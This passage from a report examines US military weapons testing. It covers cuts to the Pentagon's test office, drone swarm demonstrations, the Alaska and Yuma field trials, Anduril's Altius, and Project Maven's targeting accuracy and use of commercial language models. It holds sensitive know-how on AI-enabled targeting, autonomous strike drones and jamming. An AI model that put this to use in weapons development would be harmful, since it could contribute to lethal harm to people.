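| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The office also oversees fewer weapons programmes. Its list fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, after ranging between 237 and 266 for four years. Some of the removed programmes had finished testing, merged with others or ended, so not every removal was a loss of oversight. The office had decided that others no longer needed its attention. Even with the shorter list, each civilian post now covers nearly four programmes on average, compared with about two before the order.

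The test office oversees few projects in the "middle tier of acquisition", a streamlined route for getting new equipment to troops quickly. The law does not explicitly put these projects under the office. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to cover more of them. Some of the office's staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests.

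Hegseth defended the cuts by arguing that duplicated oversight costs money and slows the delivery of weapons. MeriTalk quotes his estimate that they would save more than $300 million a year. In November 2025 he ordered a wider overhaul that included less test oversight, and said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, the Pentagon would accept more failed purchases so that soldiers would not have to fight with outdated equipment. The Army faced that danger when the Sergeant York failed and left it with the Vulcan, which was worse.

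The Pentagon is also right that delivery is slow. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) reports that major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years in 2019. But GAO disagrees about the cause. Programmes often blame problems found in testing, while GAO attributes the delays to unrealistic initial plans, including optimistic assumptions about how the weapon will do in tests. The tests then reveal existing faults, which take time and money to correct.

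The Sergeant York's history supports most of GAO's argument. Extra operational tests did delay the gun, but so did a budget cut and trouble starting production. Weinberger ordered the tests because earlier ones had shown so little. GAO accepts part of the Pentagon's complaint. It says testing at the end of development does little to speed up delivery, and recommends involving testers from the start and testing early versions repeatedly. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Earlier and more frequent tests would need experienced testers, and the office now has fewer.

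It is unclear how much harm the cuts have done. GAO relies partly on interviews with the office's remaining staff, who said they had more programmes to cover, sometimes in fields they did not know well. They saw a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". The staff are best placed to know, but they also have an interest in restoring the office. Military Times notes that nobody has confirmed a case of a weapon reaching troops with a problem that the office missed. Such cases could take years to appear, and having fewer testers would make them harder to find.

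In December 2025 Congress told the defence secretary to request enough money for the testing office to do its legal duties, and restricted cuts to seven of its testing programmes until September 2027. By 31 July 2026, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, the testing office had taken all its unclassified annual reports off its website, so the public can no longer look up past test results there. Warren and Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked Hegseth to restore the reports (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). If the director classifies or restricts an annual report, the law still requires an unclassified version for Congress.

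## Military drones in company demonstrations and in field trials

Operational tests of large weapons come late in development and can take months. Small attack drones often cost only a few thousand dollars each, and their makers can change the software overnight, so the US armed forces also test them at shorter events. Some of these events are staged for publicity, while at others soldiers spend days trying to make the drones fail. Organisers often call both kinds "demonstrations", so a reader has to find out who chose the conditions and who counted the results.

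### The Swarm Forge showcase

On 8 January 2026, at Camp Blanding in Florida, a small group of troops launched several first-person-view drones at a column of inflatable tanks. A pilot normally flies one such drone at a time while watching the picture from its camera. Here a single operator commanded the whole group, and the targets exploded almost simultaneously. Officials called it the first "kinetic" drone swarm on American soil, meaning the first to attack with live explosives, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026). The event was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon project for trying out AI-enabled drones.

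Reports differ on how many drones flew. DefenseScoop, relying on the Pentagon's video, describes four, with a "leader" guiding the other three to their targets. Auterion (2026), the company whose software controlled the swarm, described three strike drones and three targets. Most likely, four drones flew and the leader carried no warhead, which would fit both accounts. DefenseScoop also says that only some of the four carried explosives.

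Sources also disagree about the drones used and the date of the test. A defence official said the operator had commanded three different types of drone, which would be a greater achievement than controlling a single type. But in *Pentagon’s Mass-Drone Test Signals Near-Term Deployment* (Hambling, 2026), Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, said the company had used one generic design. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026) dates the event to 13 January, but that is the date on Auterion's press release, and the Pentagon's video supports 8 January.

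The press release also exists in two versions. In the one on Auterion's website, service members "observed" the strike, while in the one in Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program* (2026), they "conducted" it. The difference matters because a company engineer may be able to use controls that would confuse a soldier. DefenseScoop reports that special operations forces, Air Force bomb-disposal staff and Marines took part, but none of the accounts identifies the operator.

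All three drones hit their targets, but they were not independent trials. They shared an operator, a network and the same weather, so a software fault could have made all three miss. As a test of a coordinated strike, the event was closer to a single trial, and the formula for unbroken success puts the lower bound on the true success rate at 5% after one success. The bound would be 37% if the drones counted as three independent trials. There may also have been rehearsals or failed attempts that nobody reported.

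Auterion nevertheless wrote that the event had proved swarm tactics to be "operational, not theoretical", in a "contested, operationally realistic environment". The press release mentions neither jamming nor anyone shooting at the drones. Meier argues that the swarm is hard to jam because its drones are much closer to each other than to the jammer. The physics is sound, since radio power in open air falls with the square of distance. A jammer one kilometre away therefore needs about 100 times the power of a drone 100 metres away for its signal to arrive equally strong. But a strike without jamming cannot show that the system works when jammed.

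The demonstration showed that the military was willing to put live warheads on drones that the operator did not steer directly, which Meier called "a historic level of trust". Inside Unmanned Systems reports that Auterion's software had already controlled a swarm of 20 drones during an Army exercise in Hawaii, and ten drones from three manufacturers at an event in Munich. It is less clear how much AI contributed in Florida. Auterion said its software had handled navigation, formation and the final approach, but the defence official, when asked, did not say whether or how the swarm had used AI.

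Swarm Forge held a larger event, Crucible 2, at the same base from 22 to 26 June. *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026), the call for proposals from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), set harder conditions than those described in January. Companies had to fly at least four drones at once, and the office wanted one system to control drones from several makers while communications were poor or cut off. It asked for technology at readiness level 6 or above, so a prototype that had worked only on a test range could qualify.

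Jamison (2026) reported in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* that the office received 133 submissions and chose 25 companies. Some would fly their drones and others would only watch, but all were to receive contracts to continue the work. In March, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) had reported that officials expected to choose companies for awards after the event. Both reports can be true if the first contracts were small, but in that case having a contract did not show that a company's drones had done well.

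Little is public about the June event. In September, Lockheed Martin (2026) wrote that its swarm software was used there and showed its ability to "successfully deliver both offensive and defensive capabilities". The company did not give the number of flights, targets or hits. In the same statement, it described another event in which its drones formed a "wall" against an attacking swarm. The wall reportedly stayed effective after two drones briefly lost contact, but the company did not give the size of either swarm or say how many attackers got through.

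### Jamming in Alaska

In late June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, held a four-day trial on an Army range near Fairbanks, Alaska. The trade publication C4ISRNET reports that five companies brought drones or radio prototypes, and that most had never flown their systems outside a laboratory. Soldiers from the 11th Airborne Division tried to jam the drones' navigation and radio links.

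The main project on trial was Artemis, a search for cheap attack drones that could fly at least 50 kilometres, find a target without GPS and crash into it. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Four Companies Selected To Provide Long-Range, One-Way Unmanned Platforms Prototypes for Evaluation* (2025) states that the office chose four companies from 165 proposals after flight demonstrations "to verify stated capabilities". Two of the four, AeroVironment and the start-up Dragoon, flew in Alaska. The other two were Ukrainian manufacturers that tested in Ukraine, each with an American software partner, one of which was Auterion.

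The table combines accounts of the trial by two reporters, Albon (2025) in *Jammed and confused* and Stockman in *Drones are key to winning wars now. The U.S. makes hardly any*.

| Drone | Main problems | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| AeroVironment's Red Dragon | Failed to launch at first; later crashed into a hillside after soldiers blocked its navigation | Hit a target with GPS, but never without it |
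| Dragoon's Sender | Engine trouble, then navigation trouble; on the second day it flew past its target, crashed and burned | On the last day, recognised an armoured vehicle and hit it, though it was not the intended target |
| Neros's Archer, a short-range drone outside the Artemis project | None reported | Hovered about three metres above the soldiers as they tried to jam it |

AeroVironment had introduced Red Dragon the month before as a drone that could operate without satellite navigation, but in Alaska it failed to do so. A company spokesman told Stockman that AeroVironment had flown an experimental version to gather data, so the version on sale may have been better. The earlier flight demonstrations had won AeroVironment and Dragoon their contracts, but they did not predict how the drones would cope with jamming.

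According to Stockman, Dragoon's hit on the last day counted as a success, although the drone chose the wrong vehicle. This was reasonable for the engineers because the drone had recognised a vehicle and steered into it, which it had not managed on earlier days. A commander would count the same flight as a failure if the vehicle belonged to friendly troops.

C4ISRNET reports that much of the soldiers' jamming equipment was more than 20 years old, dating from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that modern jammers can switch frequencies and are harder to detect. The drones' failures are therefore more worrying, and the Archer's success is weaker evidence that it can resist jamming. The Archer's radio changed frequency every time the soldiers tried to block it, but they might have done better with current equipment. The drone's pilot was Neros's chief executive, a former drone racer, so the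 flight also shows little about how well an ordinary soldier would fly it.

The soldiers also got better at jamming. By the end of the second day they had switched from jamming the radio links, which their equipment did badly, to jamming satellite navigation. By the fourth they had found that one device, a suitcase-sized box called a Magpie, worked particularly well. Albon reports that both Artemis drones had made impacts by the end of the trial and were getting closer to their targets. The drones may have faced harder conditions by then than at the start, which would make their progress more impressive.

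Neither reporter gives the total number of flights, so nobody can calculate a success rate from their accounts. The public still learned much more from the trial than from the Florida showcase, because DIU let reporters watch the failures and its project manager, Trent Emeneker, discussed them openly. He said the result was not what he had hoped for, but that it was too early to tell how much was due to jamming and how much to faulty software.

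### Fifty drones at Yuma

A year earlier, in June 2024, the Pentagon had tested defences against drones at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. An Army-led office for countering small drones invited eight companies with nine systems, chosen from about 60 proposals. The companies brought radars, cameras, jammers, machine guns, rockets and drones that attack other drones. The organisers did not tell the companies the attack scenario in advance, according to Breaking Defense's *Swarm Wars* (2024), so the trial served the same purpose as a held-out test.

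The attackers included small helicopters, slow propeller aircraft and fast jets, which came from several directions at different speeds. The plan was to launch 50 at a time, but the test lead said in the U.S. Army's *Media Roundtable on JCO Industry Day Demo #5* (2024) that the average was a little above 40, because of the weather and because some drones would not launch on time. The organisers drew a ring 500 metres from each defence system and counted how many drones got inside it.

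The number of drones that get through is a clear measure, but attacks vary in size, so a fair comparison also needs the number of attackers. If five drones get through in an attack of 50 and five in an attack of 40, the first defence has stopped 90% and the second 87.5%, even though the second had fewer targets to deal with at once.

Major Matthew Miller, one of the organisers, explained that there was no pass mark because nobody had seen enough systems face such an attack to know what a good result would be. Miller's office could rank the nine systems, but even the best might have let through too many drones to protect a base. The organisers also restricted how companies could arrange their equipment, which made the systems easier to compare, though some might have done better with a free choice of positions.

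Colonel Mike Parent, who spoke for the office, called the event "a very successful demonstration" because it had shown the United States and its allies what defences were available. When a reporter asked whether any system had stopped more than half the drones, Parent declined to answer. The analysis was unfinished, and the results were to be given to the armed services, the regional commands and the companies rather than the press.

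Keeping exact results secret is defensible, because an enemy could use them to work out how many drones to send. The armed services could still use the data, and Parent agreed with a reporter that such events are a check on companies that promise too much. But outsiders know only which companies took part, which is not evidence that their systems worked.

The Pentagon has since published some scores for attack drones. In February and March 2026, 26 manufacturers competed in the first "Gauntlet" at Fort Benning, Georgia, where soldiers helped evaluate the drones. DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026) reports that Britain's Skycutter came first with 99.3 points, about 12 ahead of Neros. The top 11 received orders, and the Pentagon planned to buy 30,000 drones for about $150 million. After a second round in September, it planned to buy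 about 60,000 from the winners, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026).

The scores combined results from several missions with soldiers' ratings of how easy each drone was to use. Skycutter came first in long-distance strikes but third in the soldiers' ratings. Officials warned that the ranking was "not a statement about the best drones in the industry", because it covered only the invited companies and the missions they flew. A drone built for long flights, for instance, might do badly inside a building. Still, a company's drone had to perform well in front of the buyer to win an order.

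### Anduril's Altius

Anduril, a defence start-up that took part at Yuma, makes the Altius, a tube-launched drone. One version is a loitering munition, which can circle until it has a target and then dive into it. In March 2025 Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, claimed that Altius drones had destroyed "hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets", according to the news site DroneXL.

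Late that year, Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reported that two Altius drones had crashed during tests in a single month, one after an 8,000-foot nosedive. DroneXL's summary adds that the tests took place at Eglin Air Force Base and that Reuters had obtained an Air Force summary of them. An Air Force spokesperson confirmed that the demonstration had happened but would not say more.

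These crashes do not disprove Luckey's claim, which was about combat in Ukraine. DroneXL contrasts the claim with a Ukrainian minister's statement that 96% of the million drones Ukraine sent to the front in 2024 were Ukrainian-made, but this does not disprove it either, since the other 4% would be 40,000 drones. Anduril initially sent about 100 Altius drones in 2023. If those did most of the damage Luckey claimed, each must have destroyed an average of at least $2 million worth of equipment, which is possible if they hit expensive targets such as air-defence radars. Britain's defence ministry, which is paying for more of the drones, says the Ukrainian navy is satisfied with them. Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment, so Luckey's figure has no public confirmation.

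Anduril's spokesperson, Shannon Prior, replied that test failures were "a natural – and intentional – part of that process" and that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours in tests, demonstrations and deployments. Reuters could not determine how many of the flights had failed.

The 2,000 hours flown are some evidence that the drone can stay in the air, but they don't measure how often it succeeds. An attack drone also has to find the right target and hit it, which takes up a tiny part of the flight. A drone that circles for three hours adds three hours to the total whether it then hits its target or misses. The 2,000 hours could come from 1,000 flights of two hours each, with ten failures or 400.

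The Wall Street Journal reported other failures at Anduril in the same week. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* lists three. In May, more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software stopped because they had not followed their instructions. In August, a mechanical fault damaged the engine of an unmanned fighter jet before a planned test flight, and an interceptor drone crashed and started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. None involved the Altius, so they are better evidence about how the company works than about that drone.

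Anduril wrote in an essay responding to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests, "We do fail … a lot." According to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company said that more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites, and that a single failure can look bad, "like a Starship blowing up on launch". Anduril called the reported failures a "tiny fraction" of its tests.

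This is a fair objection to judging a drone by two crashes, because a newspaper that reports only failures is selecting its evidence just as a company does when it films only successes. But Anduril's answer is also incomplete, since it gave a rough number of attempts for all its products together and left out the number of failures. The company could settle much of the argument by publishing how many complete missions the current Altius has flown, under what conditions, and how many succeeded.

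DroneXL emphasizes a $50 million Altius contract that the Pentagon announced on the day of the crashes. It first describes the contract as an order for more drones, then says that the money covers "testing, training and supportability". Officials must have negotiated the contract before that day, so the timing does not show that they ignored the crashes.

### Trying weapons early with soldiers

Anduril's defence is part of a wider argument that the armed forces should try weapons early, let soldiers use them, and improve them quickly. The Belfer Center's *Closing the Loop*, written by three Harvard graduate students for the Army's 173rd Airborne Brigade, argues that the Army buys drones in bulk before their makers have improved them with the soldiers who will fly them. Soldiers in the brigade said that one newer model, the Skydio X10D, lost its connection at less than two kilometres, needed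 ten minutes to start its controller, and arrived with batteries that did not fit. They also told the students that nobody had ever sought their opinion of such drones.

The report covers one brigade, and one of its authors used to command a company there, so it cannot show how common these problems are. But a soldier would notice on the first day that start-up takes ten minutes, and a manufacturer would rather learn this before building thousands of controllers. The Alaska trial also supports testing early with soldiers. Dragoon went from engine trouble to hitting a vehicle in four days, and Emeneker told C4ISRNET that engineers needed to work beside soldiers in the field "all the time". Few small companies can do this. Jamming can disrupt aircraft and mobile phones, so a test needs a remote site and several government permissions.

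Fast improvement makes reliability harder to measure. If a company flies 20 times and changes the software after every flight, the final version has flown once at most. A company that keeps adjusting its drone to the same jammers on the same range may end up with one that beats only those jammers, much as a model can learn a public benchmark without gaining the wider skill. The Belfer Center report recommends testing in phases, as with new medicines. A buyer could let the company change anything in the early phases, then freeze the design and count its successes against jammers the drone has not been tested against.

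Cheap drones make such a count affordable. The Archer costs about $2,000, so 59 of them, enough to establish a 95% success rate if every one hits, would cost about $118,000, excluding staff and the range. At the Gauntlet's average price of $5,000, 59 drones would cost $295,000, or 0.2% of the planned order.

A buyer may not need 95%. Emeneker wanted an affordable alternative to expensive munitions, not a perfect drone. If a $5,000 drone hits one time in four, each hit costs $20,000 on average, which could still be a bargain. But buying more drones makes up for the misses only if the failures are independent. If enemy jamming defeats the navigation system, all the drones are likely to miss, and buying four times as many will not help. The Alaska flights without GPS were therefore more important than the flights with it.

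A failed trial helps the buyer if it comes before a large order and changes what the buyer does next. In April 2025 a US Navy unit publicly praised a demonstration of software for controlling drone boats as "a major step forward". In July, during a Navy test meant to show off such boats, one stalled and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation, reports, citing two unnamed people, that DIU then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats. The Pentagon did not explain the pause. If the two people's account is right, the collision changed a purchase that the successful April demonstration had given nobody a reason to reconsider.

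The Alaska trial was a modest success in this sense too. DIU learned of the Artemis drones' faults before any armed service had agreed to buy them. But the poor results made it harder to find a buyer, which could discourage an office from testing so openly again. The Army learned that its own jammers had little effect on current drones. It had already issued them to soldiers, and the 11th Airborne Division would have had to use them if war had started then.

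## Project Maven and commercial AI models in the US military

Maven, the US military's best-known AI programme, searches images for targets. Its accuracy is harder to judge than a drone's, because everyone at a drone trial can see whether the drone hit its target, but nobody sees the targets that search software missed. Commanders relied on Maven in a 2026 campaign against Iran that struck about 13,000 targets, yet the public evidence on its accuracy consists of a few old figures with few details of the tests.

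### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. Cameron Stanley, head of the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO), told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that analysts had typically spent 16-hour days searching the footage for small signs of a threat.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains the system in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Maven is the whole programme, including the models that recognise objects in images. The Maven Smart System is the platform on which people see the results and act on them. Its main contractor is Palantir, a data-analysis company. A strike can go through these steps:

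1. The platform gathers satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other data. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East fed it from 179 sources.
2. Computer-vision models, which have learned from labelled pictures to recognise objects, put a yellow box around each possible target.
3. An analyst checks the label.
4. The software ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike, using criteria such as distance, fuel and time to the target.
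5. A user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result.

The platform also includes large language models, the first of which was Anthropic's Claude. Analysts can question them in ordinary English, and the models can look for patterns across thousands of detections. Palantir showed similar features in a 2023 demonstration video, in which an analyst asked an AI assistant about a battlefield and received proposed courses of action. Those features were only planned at the time, but CSIS finds the video consistent with how a former Maven technology chief later described the system, so it seems to have been a fair preview.

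### The accuracy figures

The only public comparison of Maven with human analysts seems to come from tests with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the corps' analysts. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports these figures in its summary of a Bloomberg report. The Army does not appear to have published the evaluation.

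The article gives no date for the tests. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that she began writing about Maven in about 2023, when the corps gave her an unclassified demonstration. The article mentions Maven's use against targets in Yemen and the Red Sea, so the figures probably date from 2023 or early 2024. No newer comparison appears to be public.

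Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives another set of figures, from the first combat trials, and Manson's book, *Project Maven*, gives one more.

| When | What the models examined | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Drone video from the Middle East: people, vehicles and types of building | About 80% |
| Probably 2023 or early 2024 | Objects in tests with the 18th Airborne Corps | About 60%, against 84% for analysts |
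| Not stated | Afghanistan | 70% |
| Not stated | The Philippines, where people stood in front of green jungle | 30% |

Telling a person from a building in drone video may be much easier than identifying a particular type of vehicle in a satellite image, so Maven did not necessarily get worse between 2017 and 2023. The drop from 70% to 30% is more informative because it concerns the same models in a new place. Maven's training images came largely from deserts. Technology readiness levels are a poor fit for learned software because its performance can drop when conditions differ from those in its training data.

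The precision of the gap also can't be estimated without knowing how many objects were in the Army's test. If Maven and the analysts each examined 100 objects, chance would be unlikely to explain a difference of 24 percentage points. If they examined 20 each, a gap that wide would occur about one time in ten even if both were equally good.

The 60% figure also leaves out false alarms. Suppose an area contains 50 missile launchers and 1,000 other vehicles, and Maven finds 60% of the launchers, or 30. If it also mistakes 1% of the other vehicles for launchers, it marks 40 vehicles, and 75% of them are launchers. If it mistakes 5% of them, it marks 80, and only 38% are launchers. The detection rate is 60% in both cases, but in the second an analyst would have to reject 50 of the 80 marked vehicles.

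### People and software together

Comparing Maven with analysts does not show how well they perform together, which is how the military uses them. Their combined performance depends largely on how they divide the work. Suppose Maven finds 60% of targets, an analyst finds 84%, and their mistakes are independent. If the analyst studies every image and adds whatever Maven found, the pair will miss 0.40 × 0.16 = 6.4% of targets and find about 94%. If the analyst looks only at Maven's yellow boxes, the pair can find at most 60%, and if the analyst correctly confirms 84% of those, the pair will find about 50%.

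It is unrealistic to assume that the software and its users miss targets independently, because a tank under a camouflage net is hard for both to see. But the example shows why a buyer needs to test the software with its users as well as on its own.

Software that is less accurate than an analyst can still be worth having. Analysts find 84% of the targets in the images they look at. If they have time for only half of the images, they will find about 42% of all the targets, fewer than software that examines every image and finds 60%. To match the software, they would need to review about 71% of the images (60 ÷ 84). According to CSIS, some drones recorded around the clock during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and nobody reviewed the footage. In those conditions, a system that found 60% of targets could have been a large improvement.

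The old comparison is poor evidence about Maven in 2026. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the 18th Airborne Corps and its contractors revised the platform in 90-day cycles, each tied to a military exercise. When soldiers noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they worked with the developers to improve it. At that pace, Maven would have gone through about ten more cycles by late 2026. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Paul Damchik, an Army intelligence adviser, said in November that automatic target recognition had "really earned its place". He also said that automated analysis of intelligence had been overpromised and "doesn't exist today". His criticism makes his praise more credible, but he gave no figures for either.

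### The case for speed

Stanley's testimony of May 2026 contains the Pentagon's fullest public argument for adopting AI quickly. He said that before Maven, the department separated troops from the people who developed their software, and the software was often obsolete when it arrived or solved the wrong problem. Maven's engineers, he said, worked alongside the users. He argued that because private companies spent more than $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, the Pentagon should use what they build instead of competing with them. He also said his office had cut the time to award some contracts from years to as little as 45 days.

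Stanley cited Iran as evidence that this approach worked, telling Congress, "The question now is not whether it works." He said Maven and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets and had cut targeting times "from days into seconds". Later in the same statement, he said the time needed to coordinate targeting had fallen "from weeks to hours". The two claims may describe different parts of the process, but he defined neither and gave no baseline.

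Speed matters in targeting because a mobile missile launcher may leave before a slow staff has approved a strike. The best public evidence of greater efficiency comes from the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises. Probasco found that about 20 people using Maven could match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had relied on more than 2,000. Probasco interviewed soldiers and contractors and watched one of the exercises, so this is an outside account but not an independent measurement. The exercises used practice targets, and the comparison concerns efficiency, not how often the cell chose the right target.

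Army leaders hoped that a 20-person cell would eventually make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss, which leaves 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. CSIS says the platform speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, but cites no accuracy data. GZERO Media (2026) reports that language models raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, and that Manson believes the ability to cross-check targets is quietly eroding. Both views are plausible, because faster paperwork could leave more time to check each target, or commanders could use the time saved to approve more targets.

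Stanley also said that advanced AI could sort through data faster, "and often more accurately, than any analyst alone". The 18th Airborne Corps' figures showed the opposite. His claim may be true of the current system, but he gave Congress no number to check it against.

Outsiders have also tried to measure Maven's results by counting civilian deaths. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The version published by the monitoring group Airwars, *Maven's dawn*, specifies that the analysis covers early experiments in Somalia. A rise in deaths after the military introduced AI does not show that AI caused it, because the number of strikes, the rules for approving them and the places they hit can change at the same time. The finding is still a fair answer to claims that Maven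 has already made war safer for civilians, because the burden of proof is on those making the claims.

Meanwhile, use of Maven has spread. In September, Stanley's office said that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Estimates of the number of users differ. CSIS estimated about 80,000 in May 2026, based on a reported 20,000 users a year earlier and Palantir's claim that the number doubled every six months. Stanley told Congress that month that there were more than 50,000, which would imply doubling about every nine months. Both figures show fast growth, but people may use a system because their commanders have adopted it, so neither figure measures quality.

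### The January 2026 strategy

On 12 January 2026 the Pentagon issued an AI Acceleration Strategy meant to spread Maven's methods across the department. Stanley's testimony and an August commentary, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), describe its main parts:

- Seven lead projects, known as pace-setting projects. They include Swarm Forge for drone swarms, Agent Network for AI agents in military planning, the simulation environment Ender's Foundry, and GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to commercial models.
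- First demonstrations of the projects by July 2026.
- Adoption of the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release.
- A Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring, as long as the requirements are not in law.

Under the last condition, the board cannot waive the law that requires a realistic operational test before a major weapon goes into full production. But a commercial language model is not a major weapon, and the rules for testing one are probably mostly the Pentagon's own, which the board can waive.

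GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October, reports that the strategy also directed the department to measure how new AI affects its missions. Counting the targets a headquarters processes would technically comply with that instruction, but comparing correct and mistaken identifications with and without AI would be more useful to a commander.

Kane and Chaudhry's claim that the Pentagon had missed the July deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status is too sweeping. Swarm Forge had flown its live-fire demonstration in January and held a larger event in June. Stanley had told Congress in May that GenAI.mil had more than 1.2 million users and had put over 60,000 AI agents to work. The criticism is stronger for the other projects. Stanley described the aims of Ender's Foundry and the intelligence project Open Arsenal but reported no results. He said that the US command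 for the Pacific was helping to lead Agent Network and that his office was supplying money and expertise for the command's tools.

The Pentagon may have shown more in private, since Stanley offered to brief members of Congress on each project. But an on-time demonstration would not have settled the critics' main concern, because they wanted evidence that teams had adapted the technology under conditions close to real operations. Neither GenAI.mil's user numbers nor the public accounts of Swarm Forge provide a success rate.

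### What 30 days leave time for

Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of many barriers "long overdue" and want AI to reach more of the armed forces, but they object that the Pentagon sped up adoption without building the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. In May it raised the number of advanced AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in testing facilities or staff. A presidential memorandum in June repeated the one-month target and called for AI to be reliable and controllable. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the memorandum named no office to ensure this and provided no money for it.

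They also worry about automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it. A fluent recommendation with exact coordinates may look more certain than it is. To show how unreliable the models can be, they cite the HalluLens benchmark, on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from April 2025, so the figures describe models several generations old. The width of the range is more useful to a buyer than either end because it shows how much the choice of model and task can matter.

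With only a month, a buyer without its own tests will have to rely mainly on the developer's launch benchmarks. Those scores are often accurate, but the model on sale may differ from the one tested, as with o3, and public benchmarks do not cover work with classified sensor data. Some of the Pentagon's suppliers also disclose little about how they built their models. The Air Force complained to GAO that proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

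But 30 days can be enough for a useful test, because most of the work comes before the model arrives, as with Zero Energy, the UK institute's simulated network. A military buyer could collect a few hundred realistic tasks in advance, time its own analysts on them once, and give the same tasks to each new model in its first week. Longer studies, such as one on whether analysts become careless after months with the software, could continue while a limited number of people use it.

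A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026 showed the need for such a standing test. The Pentagon had asked to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which requires contractors to remove Claude from their work for the department. Palantir says its software can run different models. Replacing the model may leave a platform's screens unchanged, but the new model may misinterpret a report that the old one interpreted correctly, so testers would need to repeat any earlier test of the platform's language features.

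Testing can also speed up adoption. Kane and Chaudhry point out that when nobody has worked out where a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and stop using it. The Pentagon's policy for Responsible AI, its term for making AI safe and trustworthy, is based on the same idea.

### GAO's review of 13 purchases

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 purchases by four parts of the government. Four of the purchases, including Maven, were the Pentagon's. GAO chose the 13 for variety, so they show how a problem arises but not how common it is.

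| Purchase | What happened |
|---|---|
| A tool to help communities plan for disasters, bought by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | Officials used an existing contract to meet a deadline. Its terms did not let them require testing after the award |
| Software for FEMA that finds storm damage in aerial images | It had trouble telling types of dwelling apart. Officials told the vendor but kept no record, and FEMA renewed for a year |
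| A tool for the Department of Veterans Affairs that looks for suicide risk in survey answers | It did not improve enough on existing methods to justify its cost, so the department retired it in January 2023 |
| Targeting software for the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle | One proposal set a licence fee of about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total. The Army rejected it |
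| Maven | Early contracts lacked clear requirements, so officials could not hold vendors to their weekly deliveries |

The first case sometimes results from moving quickly. A new contract would have taken too long, so FEMA gave up the means of finding out whether the product was improving. FEMA has since retired both of its tools. Veterans Affairs did better, because officials compared the tool with what they already had and stopped paying for the new one. But they recorded no lessons, even though the department was buying other AI tools for suicide prevention.

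Maven's managers have corrected some of their early mistakes. They now award small contracts to several vendors and test the products before making a larger purchase. They are also writing measures of model performance into the next contracts. Starting without firm requirements had let the programme move quickly and discover what users needed, but it became a problem when vendors failed to deliver and officials could not use the contracts to compel them.

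None of the four departments required its officials to record what they had learned from buying AI. GAO recommended that all four do so, and they agreed.

### What a buyer can ask for

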